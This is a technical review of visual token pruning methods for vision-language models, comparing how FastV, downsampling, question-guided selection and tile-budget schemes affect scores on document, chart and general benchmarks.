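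Downsampling also has an advantage that has little to do with redundancy. Qwen2-VL was trained on small images, but never on sequences with most of their tokens missing. The gains from training Qwen3.5-4B on pruned images suggest that some of FastV's losses may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from missing information. FastV slightly outperformed a LLaVA-1.5 retrained on pooled tokens.

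ChartQA is the exception. With 88.9% fewer tokens, downsampling scores only 24.8, compared with 32.9 for FastV and 48.4 for VisionZip. An average ChartQA image measures about 768 by 584 pixels, so shrinking each side to a third leaves 256 by 195 pixels, or roughly 60 tokens. A label 12 pixels high shrinks to 4, and all the labels become illegible at about the same reduction. Pruning keeps some labels at full sharpness, so the model can still answer questions about those.

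OCRBench also tests reading but shows no such reversal at this setting, where downsampling scores 48.8 and DART, the best pruning method, scores 41.0. This is probably because many of its images are close crops of a word or a line, with letters large enough to stay legible after downsampling, while pruning removes parts of them. The size of the text relative to the image apparently matters, not just whether the question involves reading.

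In later experiments on other models, downsampling also performed close to the best training-free pruning methods. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B with 5% of the tokens and found that downsampling kept 72.7% of its performance across fourteen benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for DivPrune. In *PixelPrune*, Wang and colleagues compared their method, which removes duplicate patches, with downsampling document images to the same number of tokens, between 50% and 77% of the original. The average score of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 75.5 to 75.3 with their method and to 75.1 with downsampling.

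Resizing lowered accuracy more on screenshots with small elements. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy on ScreenSpot Pro's scientific programs fell from 53.2 to 37.4 when about a quarter of the tokens were left.

### Questions that need the detail

The averages mix questions that need fine detail with questions that don't. To separate them, Liao and colleagues dropped every question that Qwen2-VL-7B got wrong with the full image, then split the rest by whether the model still answered correctly with the shrunken image. The table shows FastV's accuracy in each group with 75% of the tokens removed.

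| Benchmark | Shrunken image suffices | Shrunken image fails |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 87.6 | 57.8 |
| MMBench | 95.9 | 45.2 |
| MME | 96.7 | 78.9 |
| POPE | 94.8 | 65.4 |
| MMStar | 76.0 | 41.0 |
| OCRBench | 57.2 | 29.1 |
| ChartQA | 78.1 | 35.0 |
| Average of eight tests | 85.3 | 51.1 |

FastV does well on questions that can be answered at a quarter of the image's resolution, but it gets about half of the other questions wrong. VisionZip and DART show nearly the same pattern. VisionZip scores 87.2 on the first group and 49.8 on the second, and DART scores 85.5 and 53.6.

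Pruning looks safe on general tests because most of the questions the model can answer don't need the full image. On MMBench, the model scores 75.0 with the shrunken image and 78.9 with the full one, so the questions that need the full image may be as few as 5% of those it can answer. A pruning method could therefore lose all the detail that shrinking removes and still keep about 95% of its MMBench score. On OCRBench and ChartQA, at least a fifth of the questions the model can answer need the full image.

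A high relative score doesn't show that the pruned tokens repeated what the remaining ones contain. LLaVA-NeXT keeps 97.6% of its performance with 320 tokens, but the other 2,560 may hold a great deal of unique detail that the benchmark doesn't test. Those tokens are redundant for the benchmark's questions, but the model may need them when a user asks about a street sign in the background.

However, the split itself exaggerates the difference between the groups. A model answers some questions correctly by luck or by a narrow margin, and any change to the input can change those answers. Many of these questions fall in the group where the shrunken image fails, and FastV then fails on them too, whether or not they need fine detail. On POPE, where the answer is yes or no, about half of a model's correct guesses with the full image would become wrong after any change.

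For the same reason, the split can't show that pruning is better than downsampling on difficult questions. Liao and colleagues draw that conclusion from downsampling's score of zero in that group, but the group is defined as the questions that downsampling gets wrong. If the questions were sorted by FastV's failures instead, FastV would score zero and downsampling would look better. A fair comparison would have to choose the difficult questions without using either method, for example by the height of the text that contains the answer.

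Liao and colleagues also ran FastV on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, removing 75% of the tokens and keeping the question groups based on Qwen2-VL's answers. Over five general tests, LLaVA-OneVision scored 87.5 on questions that Qwen2-VL had answered correctly from the shrunken image and 61.3 on those it had got wrong. One model's lucky guesses shouldn't carry over to another, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in the questions themselves. But they didn't exclude questions that LLaVA-OneVision gets wrong with all its tokens, so some of the 26-point gap may not come from pruning.

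## What happens to small text and other fine detail

FastV's scores fall most on questions about text, as in the OCRBench drop that UniPruneBench reports for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This may be because the answer depends on detail spread over more tokens than the budget allows, so any selection would fail, or because FastV discards the few tokens that hold the answer.

A better selection of the same size can separate the two:

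full score − FastV's score = (better score − FastV's score) + (full score − better score)

The first bracket is selection error, which FastV could have avoided without extra tokens. The second is an upper bound on the loss due to the budget itself, because an even better selection might recover some of it.

### The same budget, different tokens

In *Disagree to Prune*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran FastV and seven other existing methods on InternVL3-38B at equal budgets. Every method had to choose which tokens to keep before the first layer of the language model. FastV needs attention scores from layer 2, so it ranked the tokens in a separate pass over the whole image, and the model then answered from the kept tokens alone. This is harsher than ordinary FastV, where all tokens go through the first two layers. But because every method pruned at the same point, differences in score come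 mostly from which tokens they kept.

Two of the methods use a small model, InternVL2.5-1B, which processes the whole image and the question. SGL ranks tokens by how much attention they receive from the small model while it generates its answer. IF-Prune estimates each token's importance with a trained component added to the small model. The table gives scores with 10% of the visual tokens kept. The last column shows how much of FastV's score loss IF-Prune avoids.

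| Benchmark | All tokens | FastV | SGL | IF-Prune | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 93.4 | 38.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 88% |
| ChartQA | 88.9 | 38.9 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 75% |
| InfoVQA | 77.4 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 72% |
| OCRBench | 85.4 | 44.8 | 73.4 | 81.2 | 90% |
| TextVQA | 83.7 | 68.2 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 86% |
| RefCOCO, first test split | 94.6 | 55.1 | 85.6 | 87.4 | 82% |
| MMBench | 89.2 | 82.2 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 57% |

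FastV loses 54.6 points on DocVQA and IF-Prune loses 6.3, so at least 88% of FastV's loss on documents comes from choosing the wrong tokens to keep. On the other text-rich benchmarks, the share is at least 72%. FastV loses only seven points on MMBench, so better selection could recover little there. The 8B version keeps 94% of its MMBench score under FastV, close to the 93% that UniPruneBench reports with a slightly larger fraction of tokens kept.

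Even with better token selection, pruning lowers scores more on some kinds of question than on others. IF-Prune keeps 97% of the MMBench score but only 86% on ChartQA and 85% on InfoVQA. Some of that gap could come from information lost in pruning.

The difference between the rankings is larger still at smaller budgets.

| Kept fraction | DocVQA, FastV | DocVQA, SGL | DocVQA, IF-Prune | ChartQA, FastV | ChartQA, SGL | ChartQA, IF-Prune |
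|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 19.5 | 81.5 | 77.2 | 22.5 | 60.9 | 52.2 |
| 5% | 26.9 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 28.0 | 68.3 | 63.4 |
| 10% | 38.8 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 38.9 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 90.6 | 90.4 | 57.6 | 81.3 | 84.6 |
| 40% | 71.5 | 92.8 | 92.0 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 87.5 |

SGL scores ten points higher on DocVQA with 2.5% of the visual tokens than FastV does with 40%. A DocVQA page took roughly 1,700 visual tokens in this setup, so SGL kept about 43 and FastV about 680. Most DocVQA questions ask for one name, date or number, and the tokens covering it are apparently enough. ChartQA scores fall faster as tokens are removed, even when the tokens are ranked well, probably because a chart question often compares several bars, each with its own label.

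The budget leaves out the compute needed to produce these rankings, because it counts only the tokens that the large model reads, while the small model reads all of them. SGL's small model has also already tried to answer the question before the ranking is ready. The results therefore show that a few tokens suffice for most of these questions, but not that a ranking that uses as little compute as FastV's could find them.

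### Different questions, different budgets

Li and colleagues propose PRUDENT, which lets the large model answer some questions twice. The large model first answers every question with half the average budget K, and a second small model, InternVL3-2B, answers from the full image. Where the two disagree, the large model answers again with a budget of 2K, for at most a quarter of the questions. The average is therefore at most K/2 + ¼ · 2K = K.

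PRUDENT scores 91.1 on DocVQA and 83.8 on ChartQA with 10% of the tokens on average. Part of its lead over IF-Prune comes from combining IF-Prune's ranking with SGL's. With the ranking held fixed, answering some questions a second time adds about two points on text-rich benchmarks. Choosing those questions at random does worse than answering every question once, so the gain depends on finding the questions whose answers the first pass damaged.

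The small model is a good detector because most of the questions damaged by pruning are easy for a model given all the image tokens. Across 16 benchmarks and both model sizes, the large model answered 20.4% of all questions correctly with the full image but incorrectly when FastV kept only 10% of the tokens. InternVL3-2B, using all the tokens, answered about 80% of these correctly. With IF-Prune, such failures made up 6.4% of all questions.

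### Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4

The same pattern appears in models that do not tile the image. IF-Prune's released estimator only works with InternVL2.5-1B, so this comparison uses SGL with a small model of the same family. Each cell gives the scores with all tokens, with FastV and with SGL.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-8B, 10% kept | Qwen3-VL-32B, 10% kept | Gemma 4 31B, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 95.5 / 29.0 / 93.0 | 96.2 / 33.4 / 93.2 | 93.0 / 23.1 / 85.5 |
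| ChartQA | 85.2 / 23.1 / 74.9 | 87.3 / 22.4 / 60.0 | 68.0 / 36.6 / 52.0 |
| InfoVQA | 82.0 / 27.6 / 73.8 | 86.4 / 30.5 / 76.1 | 78.4 / 22.4 / 66.4 |
| TextVQA | 82.1 / 35.5 / 80.0 | 83.5 / 60.3 / 80.8 | 75.8 / 49.6 / 73.5 |
| OCRBench | 85.5 / 7.1 / 51.1 | 86.3 / 34.3 / 52.4 | 83.9 / 44.1 / 67.9 |
| MMBench | 84.6 / 57.8 / 73.5 | 88.1 / 71.0 / 78.5 | 84.1 / 77.3 / 80.1 |

FastV loses at least 60 points on DocVQA in all three models, and SGL avoids nearly all of that loss in the two Qwen models. Gemma 4 does worse on DocVQA even with twice the fraction of tokens kept. FastV's scores are less certain on these models than on InternVL, because the study reported how most of the other methods behave under light pruning but did not report this for FastV.

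SGL works well except on OCRBench, where Qwen3-VL-8B keeps only 60% of its score, compared with 97% on DocVQA. This is probably because many OCRBench images are so small that keeping 10% of their tokens may leave only a handful. InternVL3 enlarges the same images to at least one full tile and averages roughly 1,000 tokens per image, so keeping 10% leaves about 100.

A small model's attention isn't always the best guide to which tokens to keep, either. On Gemma 4 with 20% of the tokens, MMTok, which selects tokens that together cover the image and the question, scores 65.3 on ChartQA, less than three points below the full model. SGL scores 52.0 and PRUDENT 56.0, so much of SGL's loss on charts with Gemma also comes from choosing the wrong tokens.

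### The thumbnail alone

Li and colleagues tested a model without fine detail by giving InternVL3-38B only the thumbnail, 256 tokens in all. The thumbnail's share of the usual sequence varies with the benchmark. If losing fine detail were FastV's only problem, FastV should do at least as well as this thumbnail-only model.

| Benchmark | Thumbnail's share of tokens | Thumbnail alone | FastV, 20% kept | IF-Prune, 20% kept | All tokens |
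|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 15% | 64.3 | 52.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 |
| ChartQA | 18% | 79.8 | 57.6 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| InfoVQA | 20% | 46.0 | 41.0 | 70.9 | 77.4 |
| TextVQA | 16% | 72.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 | 83.7 |

On documents, charts and infographics, the model does better with every tile removed than with the fifth of the tokens that FastV keeps. FastV must therefore be losing coarse information as well as fine detail. On TextVQA, FastV does better, perhaps because the questions often concern one sign or label in a photograph, which attention can single out.

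Running the model on the thumbnail alone also gives a rough measure of how much each benchmark depends on the tiles. Without the tiles, the model loses 29.1 points on DocVQA and 31.4 on InfoVQA. It loses nothing on MMBench, where it scores 89.4, and almost nothing on the first RefCOCO split, where it scores 94.4. Lost fine detail therefore doesn't explain why FastV scores only 55.1 on that split with 10% of the tokens, since the questions don't require fine detail.

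This comparison is similar to VTC-Bench's split of questions by whether a shrunken image is enough to answer them, but it compares whole benchmarks. IF-Prune keeps 97% of the score on DocVQA with a fifth of the tokens, even though that benchmark tests fine detail. A method can therefore preserve small text under heavy pruning if the question specifies which text matters.

### When the answer itself is gone

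A token selection can fail because it removes the answer or something else the model needs to find or interpret the answer. To see how often selections fail by removing the answer, Li and colleagues located the answer's text in the images of the text-rich benchmarks. They then counted the failures in which PRUDENT's first pass had removed every token over that text.

| Visual tokens kept in the first pass | InternVL3-38B | InternVL3-8B |
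|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49.2% | 47.2% |
| 1% | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| 2.5% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| 5% | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 12.3% | 8.9% |

With 10% of the tokens kept, at least part of the answer's text survived in about nine out of ten failures. A number may have lost a digit, or an amount may have lost the row label that identifies it. These figures are for PRUDENT's ranking, which finds the relevant text much better than FastV's does, so FastV probably removes the whole answer more often.

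Another experiment tests what the model does when none of the remaining tokens cover the answer. It uses 820 questions that InternVL3-38B or InternVL3-8B got wrong under this condition, with 1% of the tokens left. In each image, the researchers replaced the correct text with the model's wrong answer, which made that answer correct. They then ran the model on the edited image, keeping the tokens at the same positions as before.

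After the page was edited, the pruned model repeated its answer in about 90% of cases, and its confidence changed by a median of only 0.017. Its confidence was no higher when the page matched its answer than when the page contradicted it. With all tokens, the answer changed to match the edit in 75% of cases for the 38B model and 70% for the 8B model.

A possible objection to counting tokens by position is that the encoder lets the patches of a tile attend to one another before pruning, so a surviving token could carry some of the content of its deleted neighbours. Given this result, the surviving tokens in these images evidently carried too little of that content to matter. But the experiment only includes questions that the pruned model had already failed, so it leaves out any case where the surviving tokens carried enough to answer correctly.

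### A search for better subsets

SGL and IF-Prune select tokens for one known question. Selection is harder for an assistant that keeps an image in memory, because the remaining tokens must work for any question. In *How Much Can We Prune?*, Cho, Borse and colleagues (2026) searched for the best single subset of tokens for each image, using far more computation than would be practical. They used Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemma 4 E4B on 900 images from nine benchmarks.

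A stronger model, GPT-5.6-SOL, first wrote about 34 short questions and answers for each image. The search then looks for the subset S of a given size that maximizes

F(S) = (1/M) · Σⱼ fⱼ(S)

where M is the number of generated questions and fⱼ measures how well the pruned model supports the answer to question j:

fⱼ(S) = exp[(1/Lⱼ) · Σ log p(next token of the answer | question j, S, answer so far)]

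Here Lⱼ is the length of the answer in tokens, and fⱼ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to those tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, fⱼ is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Unlike a count of correct answers, fⱼ reflects small improvements.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search adds one token at a time:

1. It starts with no visual tokens.
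2. It draws a fifth of the generated questions at random.
3. It tries each remaining token in turn and computes the average fⱼ over the drawn questions.
4. It keeps the token with the highest average for good and returns to step 2.

The search stops once it has selected 30% of the tokens. Each smaller subset is contained in the larger ones, so one run covers every budget up to 30%. For a DocVQA image with 945 tokens and 16 questions, the search added 284 tokens and scored about 900,000 pairs of a question and a candidate subset, which took 28 minutes on one H100 data-centre GPU.

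The scoring doesn't use the benchmark's own questions. The table gives average relative scores for Qwen3-VL-4B on a smaller set of 180 images. The second column shows the best score among 14 existing methods at each budget.

| Kept fraction | FastV | Best existing method | Search | Search without overlapping questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.3 | 63.0 | 79.2 | 70.5 |
| 10% | 55.6 | 73.1 | 89.2 | 77.2 |
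| 20% | 70.7 | 83.5 | 96.2 | 91.4 |
| 30% | 82.2 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 91.3 |

With 10% of the tokens, FastV loses 44.4% of the score achieved with all tokens, and the search loses 10.8%. At least three quarters of FastV's loss therefore comes from keeping the wrong tokens, even though the search has to use the same subset for every question about an image. On the full set of 900 images, averaged over token budgets from 5% to 30%, the search beat FastV by 18.4 points on Qwen3-VL-4B and by 10.8 points on Gemma 4 E4B.

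Much of the search's lead over existing methods comes from documents and charts. On Qwen3-VL-4B, it stays well ahead of every existing method on DocVQA and InfoVQA at all the budgets compared. Its lead on ChartQA is also large, mainly at small and moderate budgets. On Gemma 4 E4B, the search is clearly ahead on the same three benchmarks, though its lead shrinks as the budget grows. These results count against the idea that pruning fails on dense pages because their detail is spread too widely, since the search should then have helped least on those pages.

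The paper presents one chart as a favourable example. The question asks for the revenue of Ernst & Young, which is 249.5 million dollars. With the subset from the search, the model answers correctly. With other methods, it answers 118.5, 104.8 and 1,900, which are the revenues of three other firms in the chart. In these cases the model can still read numbers but no longer matches them to the right name.

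The last column of the table calls for caution because some of the generated questions ask about the same facts as the benchmark does. When Cho and colleagues removed those questions and searched again, the score at 10% fell to 77.2, only four points above the best existing method, and the lead at 30% almost disappeared. This drop overstates the effect of the overlap, because without those questions nothing leads the search to keep the parts of the image they ask about. In another test, the generator received no information about the benchmarks, and the search still scored 86.1 at 10%.

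The number of questions matters most on DocVQA and InfoVQA. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, using a quarter of the generated questions lowered the score at 10% from 89.2 to 76.2. A dense page may hold hundreds of facts, and 34 questions cannot cover them all. The search keeps the tokens needed to answer its questions, so its success on documents only shows that it preserves the facts that people and question generators tend to ask about.

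### Achievable, but not the limit

The search gives only a lower bound on how much pruning is possible, despite the paper's title, because better subsets than the ones it finds may exist. On TextVQA with Qwen3-VL-4B, better subsets do exist, since several existing methods outperform the search at larger budgets.

The search worked better when it scored candidate tokens on only some of the generated questions at each step. With 20% of the tokens, it kept 93.4% of the full score when it drew a fifth of the questions, compared with 75.6% when it used all of them. Adding the token that looks best at each step can lead to a poor combination. Drawing half of the questions at each step also gave a higher final average over all the generated questions than using the full set throughout.

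These experiments also keep the model's weights fixed. A model trained on pruned images, as Qwen3.5-4B was in *Glance, then Select*, might extract more information from the same subsets.

Longer answers show how much these subsets leave out. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to describe each image from the same subsets, and another model rated the descriptions from 0 to 5. At 10%, the short-answer scores in this table are slightly lower than those above because they come from an earlier set of generated questions.

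| Kept fraction | Short answers, relative score | Description, search | Description, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.6 | 2.64 | 3.86 |
| 20% | 93.4 | 2.99 | 3.69 |
| 30% | 96.2 | 3.14 | 3.62 |

With 30% of the tokens, short answers are nearly as good as with the full image, but descriptions are still half a point worse. Descriptions reveal losses that don't show up in answers to a few questions, as captions did in the original FastV tests.

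### Transcribing a whole page

Transcription is the extreme case, because the model must reproduce every word. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *FastOCR* that virtually every visual token of a document may correspond to a character or a structural element, so permanently deleting any of them does damage. They compared methods on OmniDocBench, where a model converts pages into text, formulas and tables. The table gives relative scores for Qwen2.5-VL at two levels of attention computation per generated token.

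| Method | 67% of full attention computation | 58% of full attention computation |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| VisionZip | 87.1 | 57.9 |
| FastOCR | 99.5 | 98.0 |

With FastV, the error rate for plain text, where 0 is a perfect copy and 1 means that nothing matches, rises from 0.16 to 0.91. VisionZip does far better with the same computation, so a poor choice of tokens must again account for much of FastV's loss. VisionZip also merges discarded tokens into the ones it keeps, which may help. But its score still drops by 29 points between the two settings, much more than one would expect if the remaining tokens still contained the whole page.

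Transcription plausibly needs nearly every token that covers print, but the claim that it needs virtually every token is too strong where the paper is blank. Removing duplicate patches barely lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on DocVQA, although that benchmark tests question answering rather than transcription.

FastOCR avoids the problem by never deleting anything. When a model transcribes a page, its attention rests on a small area and moves along with the text. FastOCR uses this as follows:

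1. During the first few generated tokens, it measures how much attention each layer pays to the image and picks a few "focal" layers with the highest share. On average these give 42% of their attention to the image, compared with 14% in the other layers.
2. From then on, the focal layers look at all the visual tokens and select the ones with the highest attention scores, for example the top 5%.
3. The layers that follow use only this selection, until the next focal layer updates it.
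4. For the next generated token, the first layers start from the previous selection, because the relevant area will have moved only slightly.

The 5% figure therefore applies to most layers, but not all. A few layers in the middle and later parts of the network still attend to the whole page at every step, and the method needs them to find the next word. FastV ranks tokens after layer 2, where the model attends little to the image during transcription.

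FastOCR's savings also differ from FastV's. All visual tokens go through the prefill and stay in memory, so FastOCR reduces neither prefill computation nor memory use. It speeds up generation, where one step fell from 54 to 39 milliseconds with twelve pages processed at once. This suits transcription, which produces long outputs, but would save almost no time on a one-word answer.

### One invoice, two tasks

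These results are compatible because the tasks need different amounts of the page. A short answer to one question needs only a few regions, a subset of tokens meant to support any question must cover many, and a transcription needs all the text.

The page measures 1,024 by 1,440 pixels, and Qwen3-VL turns it into 1,440 tokens, arranged in 45 rows of 32. Half of them, 720, cover print, and the letters are 20 pixels high. The total is printed on a line near the bottom, where its label takes four tokens and the amount takes five. The budget is 10% of the tokens, or 144.

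| Use of the 144 tokens | Finding the total | Transcribing the page |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | All five tokens of the amount survive about once in 100,000 tries | About 72 of the 720 printed tokens, scattered over the page |
| Best selection for the task | The 9 tokens of the line, with 135 left for context | At most 144 of the 720 printed tokens |
| Shrinking the whole page | Letters about 6 pixels high, so digits are doubtful | Letters about 6 pixels high throughout |
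| Rough overview and one sharp region | 88 tokens for the overview, 56 for the area around the total | Less than 4% of the page is sharp |
| A new selection for each word, with nothing deleted | Works, but saves little on a short answer | Each line is available when the model reaches it |

For the total, the budget is 16 times as large as the line requires, so a method that gets the total wrong has kept the wrong tokens. For the transcription, even a perfect selection leaves out four fifths of the print, because covering all of it takes at least 50% of the page's tokens and the budget is 10%. The model has to guess the missing text. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model with deleted tokens read "Classic Boat Museum" as "Glassed Bottle Museum".

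The overview with one sharp region lets a method choose detail before the encoder runs. In the example, the overview shows the page at a quarter of its width and height, which is enough to recognize the layout but not to read the amount. The sharp region is 448 by 128 pixels and holds the label, the amount and the lines around them at full resolution. Because the sharp region's tokens form one connected block, the amount is unlikely to lose a digit or its label, which can happen when a method ranks tokens one by one. The encoder also processes fewer patches.

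In the Qwen3.5-4B experiments in *Glance, then Select*, encoding only the predicted answer regions at full resolution worked better than training the model to use DivPrune's selection, which supports this approach. Part of the gain may come from the trained network that predicts the regions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sharp regions. The method also depends on the question being about a few parts of the image, whereas a request like "copy out this invoice" makes every region relevant.

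The example also shows when a longer sequence is more redundant. Suppose the invoice has twice as many items on a page twice as long, with print of the same size. The sequence grows to 2,880 tokens, but the invoice total still takes nine, so the share needed to answer the question about it falls by half. The transcription now needs 1,440 tokens, still half of the sequence. If the page stays the same and its resolution doubles in each direction, everything on it, including the total, takes four times as many tokens. Many of those tokens may be unnecessary if the print was already legible, but downsampling could then remove them just as well.

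## Dividing the token budget among tiles

FastV puts all visual tokens into one ranking, so it can keep most of one tile and almost nothing of another. Several methods for tiled images avoid this by first deciding how many tokens each tile may keep, then selecting that many within the tile. They also choose tokens before the language model runs, so the position bias of its attention cannot affect the ranking.

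### HiRED: a budget from the encoder's attention

Arif, Yoon and colleagues, in *HiRED*, presented such a method at the AAAI conference in 2025. It uses the class token, an extra token that CLIP adds to the patches to collect a summary of the whole image. The attention that the class token gives to a patch is a rough measure of the patch's importance. HiRED works like this on LLaVA-NeXT:

1. It gives half of the budget to the thumbnail.
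2. It takes the class token's attention in the first encoder layer for the thumbnail and adds it up over the area that each tile covers. The tiles share the other half of the budget in proportion to these sums.
3. Within the thumbnail and each tile, it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the class token near the end of the encoder.

HiRED uses attention from two layers because first-layer attention follows the visible objects, while late-layer attention concentrates on the patches where the encoder has stored the most information, including some in the background.

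In an ablation, dividing the budget evenly scored 48.8 on DocVQA, compared with 59.2 for the method above. The gap on TextVQA was smaller, with scores of 52.2 and 54.8. The even split also cut the thumbnail's share of the budget from a half to a fifth, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from weighting the tiles.

### Budgets guided by the thumbnail

Liu and colleagues, whose AAAI 2026 paper analyses how tiles and thumbnail complement each other, also measure a tile's importance by the attention its area receives in the thumbnail. They keep the budgets closer together, though. If R is the overall kept fraction and n the number of tiles, tile j keeps the fraction

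rⱼ = R · (1 + σⱼ − 1/n)

where the weights σⱼ come from the attention sums and add up to one. With four tiles, each keeps between 75% and 175% of an equal share. The thumbnail keeps the fraction R.

The printed formula for σⱼ would make the budgets almost equal, because it divides the differences in attention by ten. But in one of the paper's examples with R = 10%, one tile keeps 19% of its tokens and the others keep 7% or 8%. The code apparently weights the tiles more unevenly than the paper describes.

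On LLaVA-NeXT-7B with 25% of the tokens kept, the average relative score on five tests was 94.2% with equal budgets and 95.6% with weighted budgets. More than half of that gain came from MM-Vet, while TextVQA rose only from 60.1 to 60.6. Also using the thumbnail's attention to choose individual tokens raised the average to 96.7%.

The same budgets helped FastV more. With 10% of the tokens kept, they raised its average on five tests by 5.3% and its POPE score by 8.2 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this to less position bias, which is plausible because a quota for each tile limits how many tokens FastV can take from the last tiles. But they did not test FastV with equal quotas. Window FastV used equal quotas on LLaVA-1.5 and recovered most of FastV's deficit, so having quotas at all may matter more than how they are weighted.

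### 320 tokens for a thumbnail and four tiles

Suppose LLaVA-NeXT receives a 672 by 672 pixel advertisement. A product fills most of the two left tiles. The bottom-right tile looks blank in the thumbnail but contains one line of small print with the price. The line covers ten tokens in that tile, and its letters are 10 pixels high there but only 5 in the thumbnail.

The budget is 320 of 2,880 tokens. The attention shares of the four tiles are 58%, 32%, 8% and 2%, as in an illustration from the HiRED paper. The thumbnail-guided column uses these shares as σⱼ. The last column uses the same formula but assumes the weights come from the question and that the question matches only the small-print tile.

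| | Equal shares | HiRED | Thumbnail-guided | Question-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail | 64 | 160 | 64 | 64 |
| Tile with 58% of attention | 64 | 92 | 85 | 48 |
| Tile with 32% | 64 | 51 | 68 | 48 |
| Tile with 8% | 64 | 12 | 53 | 48 |
| Small-print tile, 2% | 64 | 3 | 49 | 112 |

HiRED keeps at most three of the line's ten tokens, so the price is probably lost however well the method selects within the tile. The large thumbnail budget doesn't help, because the price is hard to read in the thumbnail even with every token. This tile would receive ten tokens only if the total budget reached 1,000.

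With equal shares, the tile gets six times as many tokens as the whole line needs. The line could still be lost if the selection favours background patches, but the budget is no longer too small to keep it. The thumbnail-guided formula also leaves enough tokens, since every tile keeps at least three quarters of its equal share.

HiRED's scheme is riskiest for images that combine large objects with small print. On a page filled with text, attention is probably spread more evenly across the tiles.

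### Using the question to weight the tiles

The thumbnail cannot show which tile the user is asking about. *HERO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the question can identify it, by giving LLaVA-NeXT-7B the thumbnail and one tile. On TextVQA, the thumbnail alone scored 54.1. Adding the tile most similar to the thumbnail raised the score to 55.7, and adding the tile that CLIP matched best to the question raised it to 57.1. Adding the tile that matched the question worst gave 53.0, lower than the thumbnail alone.

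HERO sets each tile's token budget by giving equal weight to the tile's visual importance and its relevance to the question. With 20% of the tokens kept, equal budgets scored 45.8 on OCRBench and budgets based only on visual importance scored 46.1. The full method scored 48.6 in the main results table. The ablation table lists 52.4, but this is the main table's score with 40% of the tokens kept, so considering the question probably adds 2.5 points rather than 6.3.

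Wei, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and Query-Aware Visual Token Pruning for High-Resolution LVLMs*, use the question twice and also vary the budget between images:

1. **Image.** The method measures how varied the thumbnail is by H = 1 − ‖v̄‖², where v̄ is the average of its token vectors after scaling each to length one. If all the vectors point the same way, H is zero. Images with a higher H get more tokens, within limits of 0.72 and 2 times the average budget.
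2. **Tile.** CLIP compares the question with each tile, and the result supplies the weights in Liu and colleagues' formula.
3. **Token.** Each token's score combines the thumbnail's attention to that spot, the tile's own attention and the token's best match with any word in the question.

When an average of 25% of tokens were kept, an image of a snowy slope received 516 tokens and one of a crowded baseball scene received 860. The first step requires the mean and spread of H over the whole benchmark, so a deployed system would have to estimate them from earlier images.

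On eight tests with LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this method kept 98.0% of the unpruned performance with 25% of the tokens and 94.8% with 10%. HERO kept 97.8% and 94.1% at the same budgets. Varying the budget between images contributed only 0.2 points at either setting. Matching tokens to individual words raised the TextVQA score only from 59.3 to 59.4.

On TextVQA, the only text-rich test of the eight, HiRED slightly outscored the hierarchical method, by 60.0 to 59.4 at 25% and 58.5 to 58.1 at 10%. This comparison is fairly reliable because Wei and colleagues ran HiRED themselves. But they copied most of the scores for Liu and colleagues' method from a paper where the unpruned model scored 64.9 on TextVQA instead of 61.4.

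### MR-Pruner: the thumbnail against the tiles

Han, Lee and colleagues, in *MR-Pruner*, treat all the tiles as one group and the thumbnail as another. Their method therefore divides the budget between two resolutions, without a quota for each tile. It takes the length of a token's vector as a measure of its information and proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the budget K in proportion to the average vector length in each group. The thumbnail gets K · L₁ / (L₁ + L₂), where L₁ is its average length and L₂ that of the tiles.
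2. Within each group, it scores a token by adding up the lengths of all tokens with similar vectors, weighted by their similarity.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring tile tokens.
4. Each deleted tile token raises the scores of similar thumbnail tokens. The method then chooses which thumbnail tokens to keep.

The average lengths in the two groups are close, so the thumbnail gets roughly half of the budget although it has only a fifth of the tokens. This is nearly the same split as in HiRED. Step 2 gives higher scores to tokens that resemble many others, whereas DivPrune selects tokens that differ from each other.

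Step 4 scores tokens across resolutions so that content deleted from the tiles remains in the thumbnail. This works for large objects but not for the price in the advertisement, which is illegible in the thumbnail.

With 10% of the tokens kept on LLaVA-NeXT-8B, Han and colleagues report an average loss of 3.6% for MR-Pruner. This matches the average number of points lost on the seven tests other than MME. Over all eight tests, MR-Pruner keeps an average of about 95.1% of the original score, a loss of 4.9%, while FastV keeps 91.0%. On TextVQA, the only text-rich test, the score falls from 65.4 to 60.9 with MR-Pruner and to 53.5 with FastV.

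Which tokens are kept matters more here than how the budget is divided. The TextVQA score fell from 60.9 to 59.5 when Han and colleagues kept the same fraction of both groups, and to 54.2 when they scored tokens without adding up the lengths of similar ones.

### How far the results reach

The table gives average relative scores. The scores for HiRED, HERO and MR-Pruner were calculated from their published results. The kept fractions are fractions of the full 2,880 tokens.

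| Method | Model | Kept | Average relative score | Text-rich tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRED | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 20% | 92.8 | 4 of 8 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10% | 91.6 | 1 of 8 |
| HERO | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 20% | 96.5 | 3 of 10 |
| MR-Pruner | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 10% | 95.1 | 1 of 8 |
| Hierarchical method | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10% | 94.8 | 1 of 8 |

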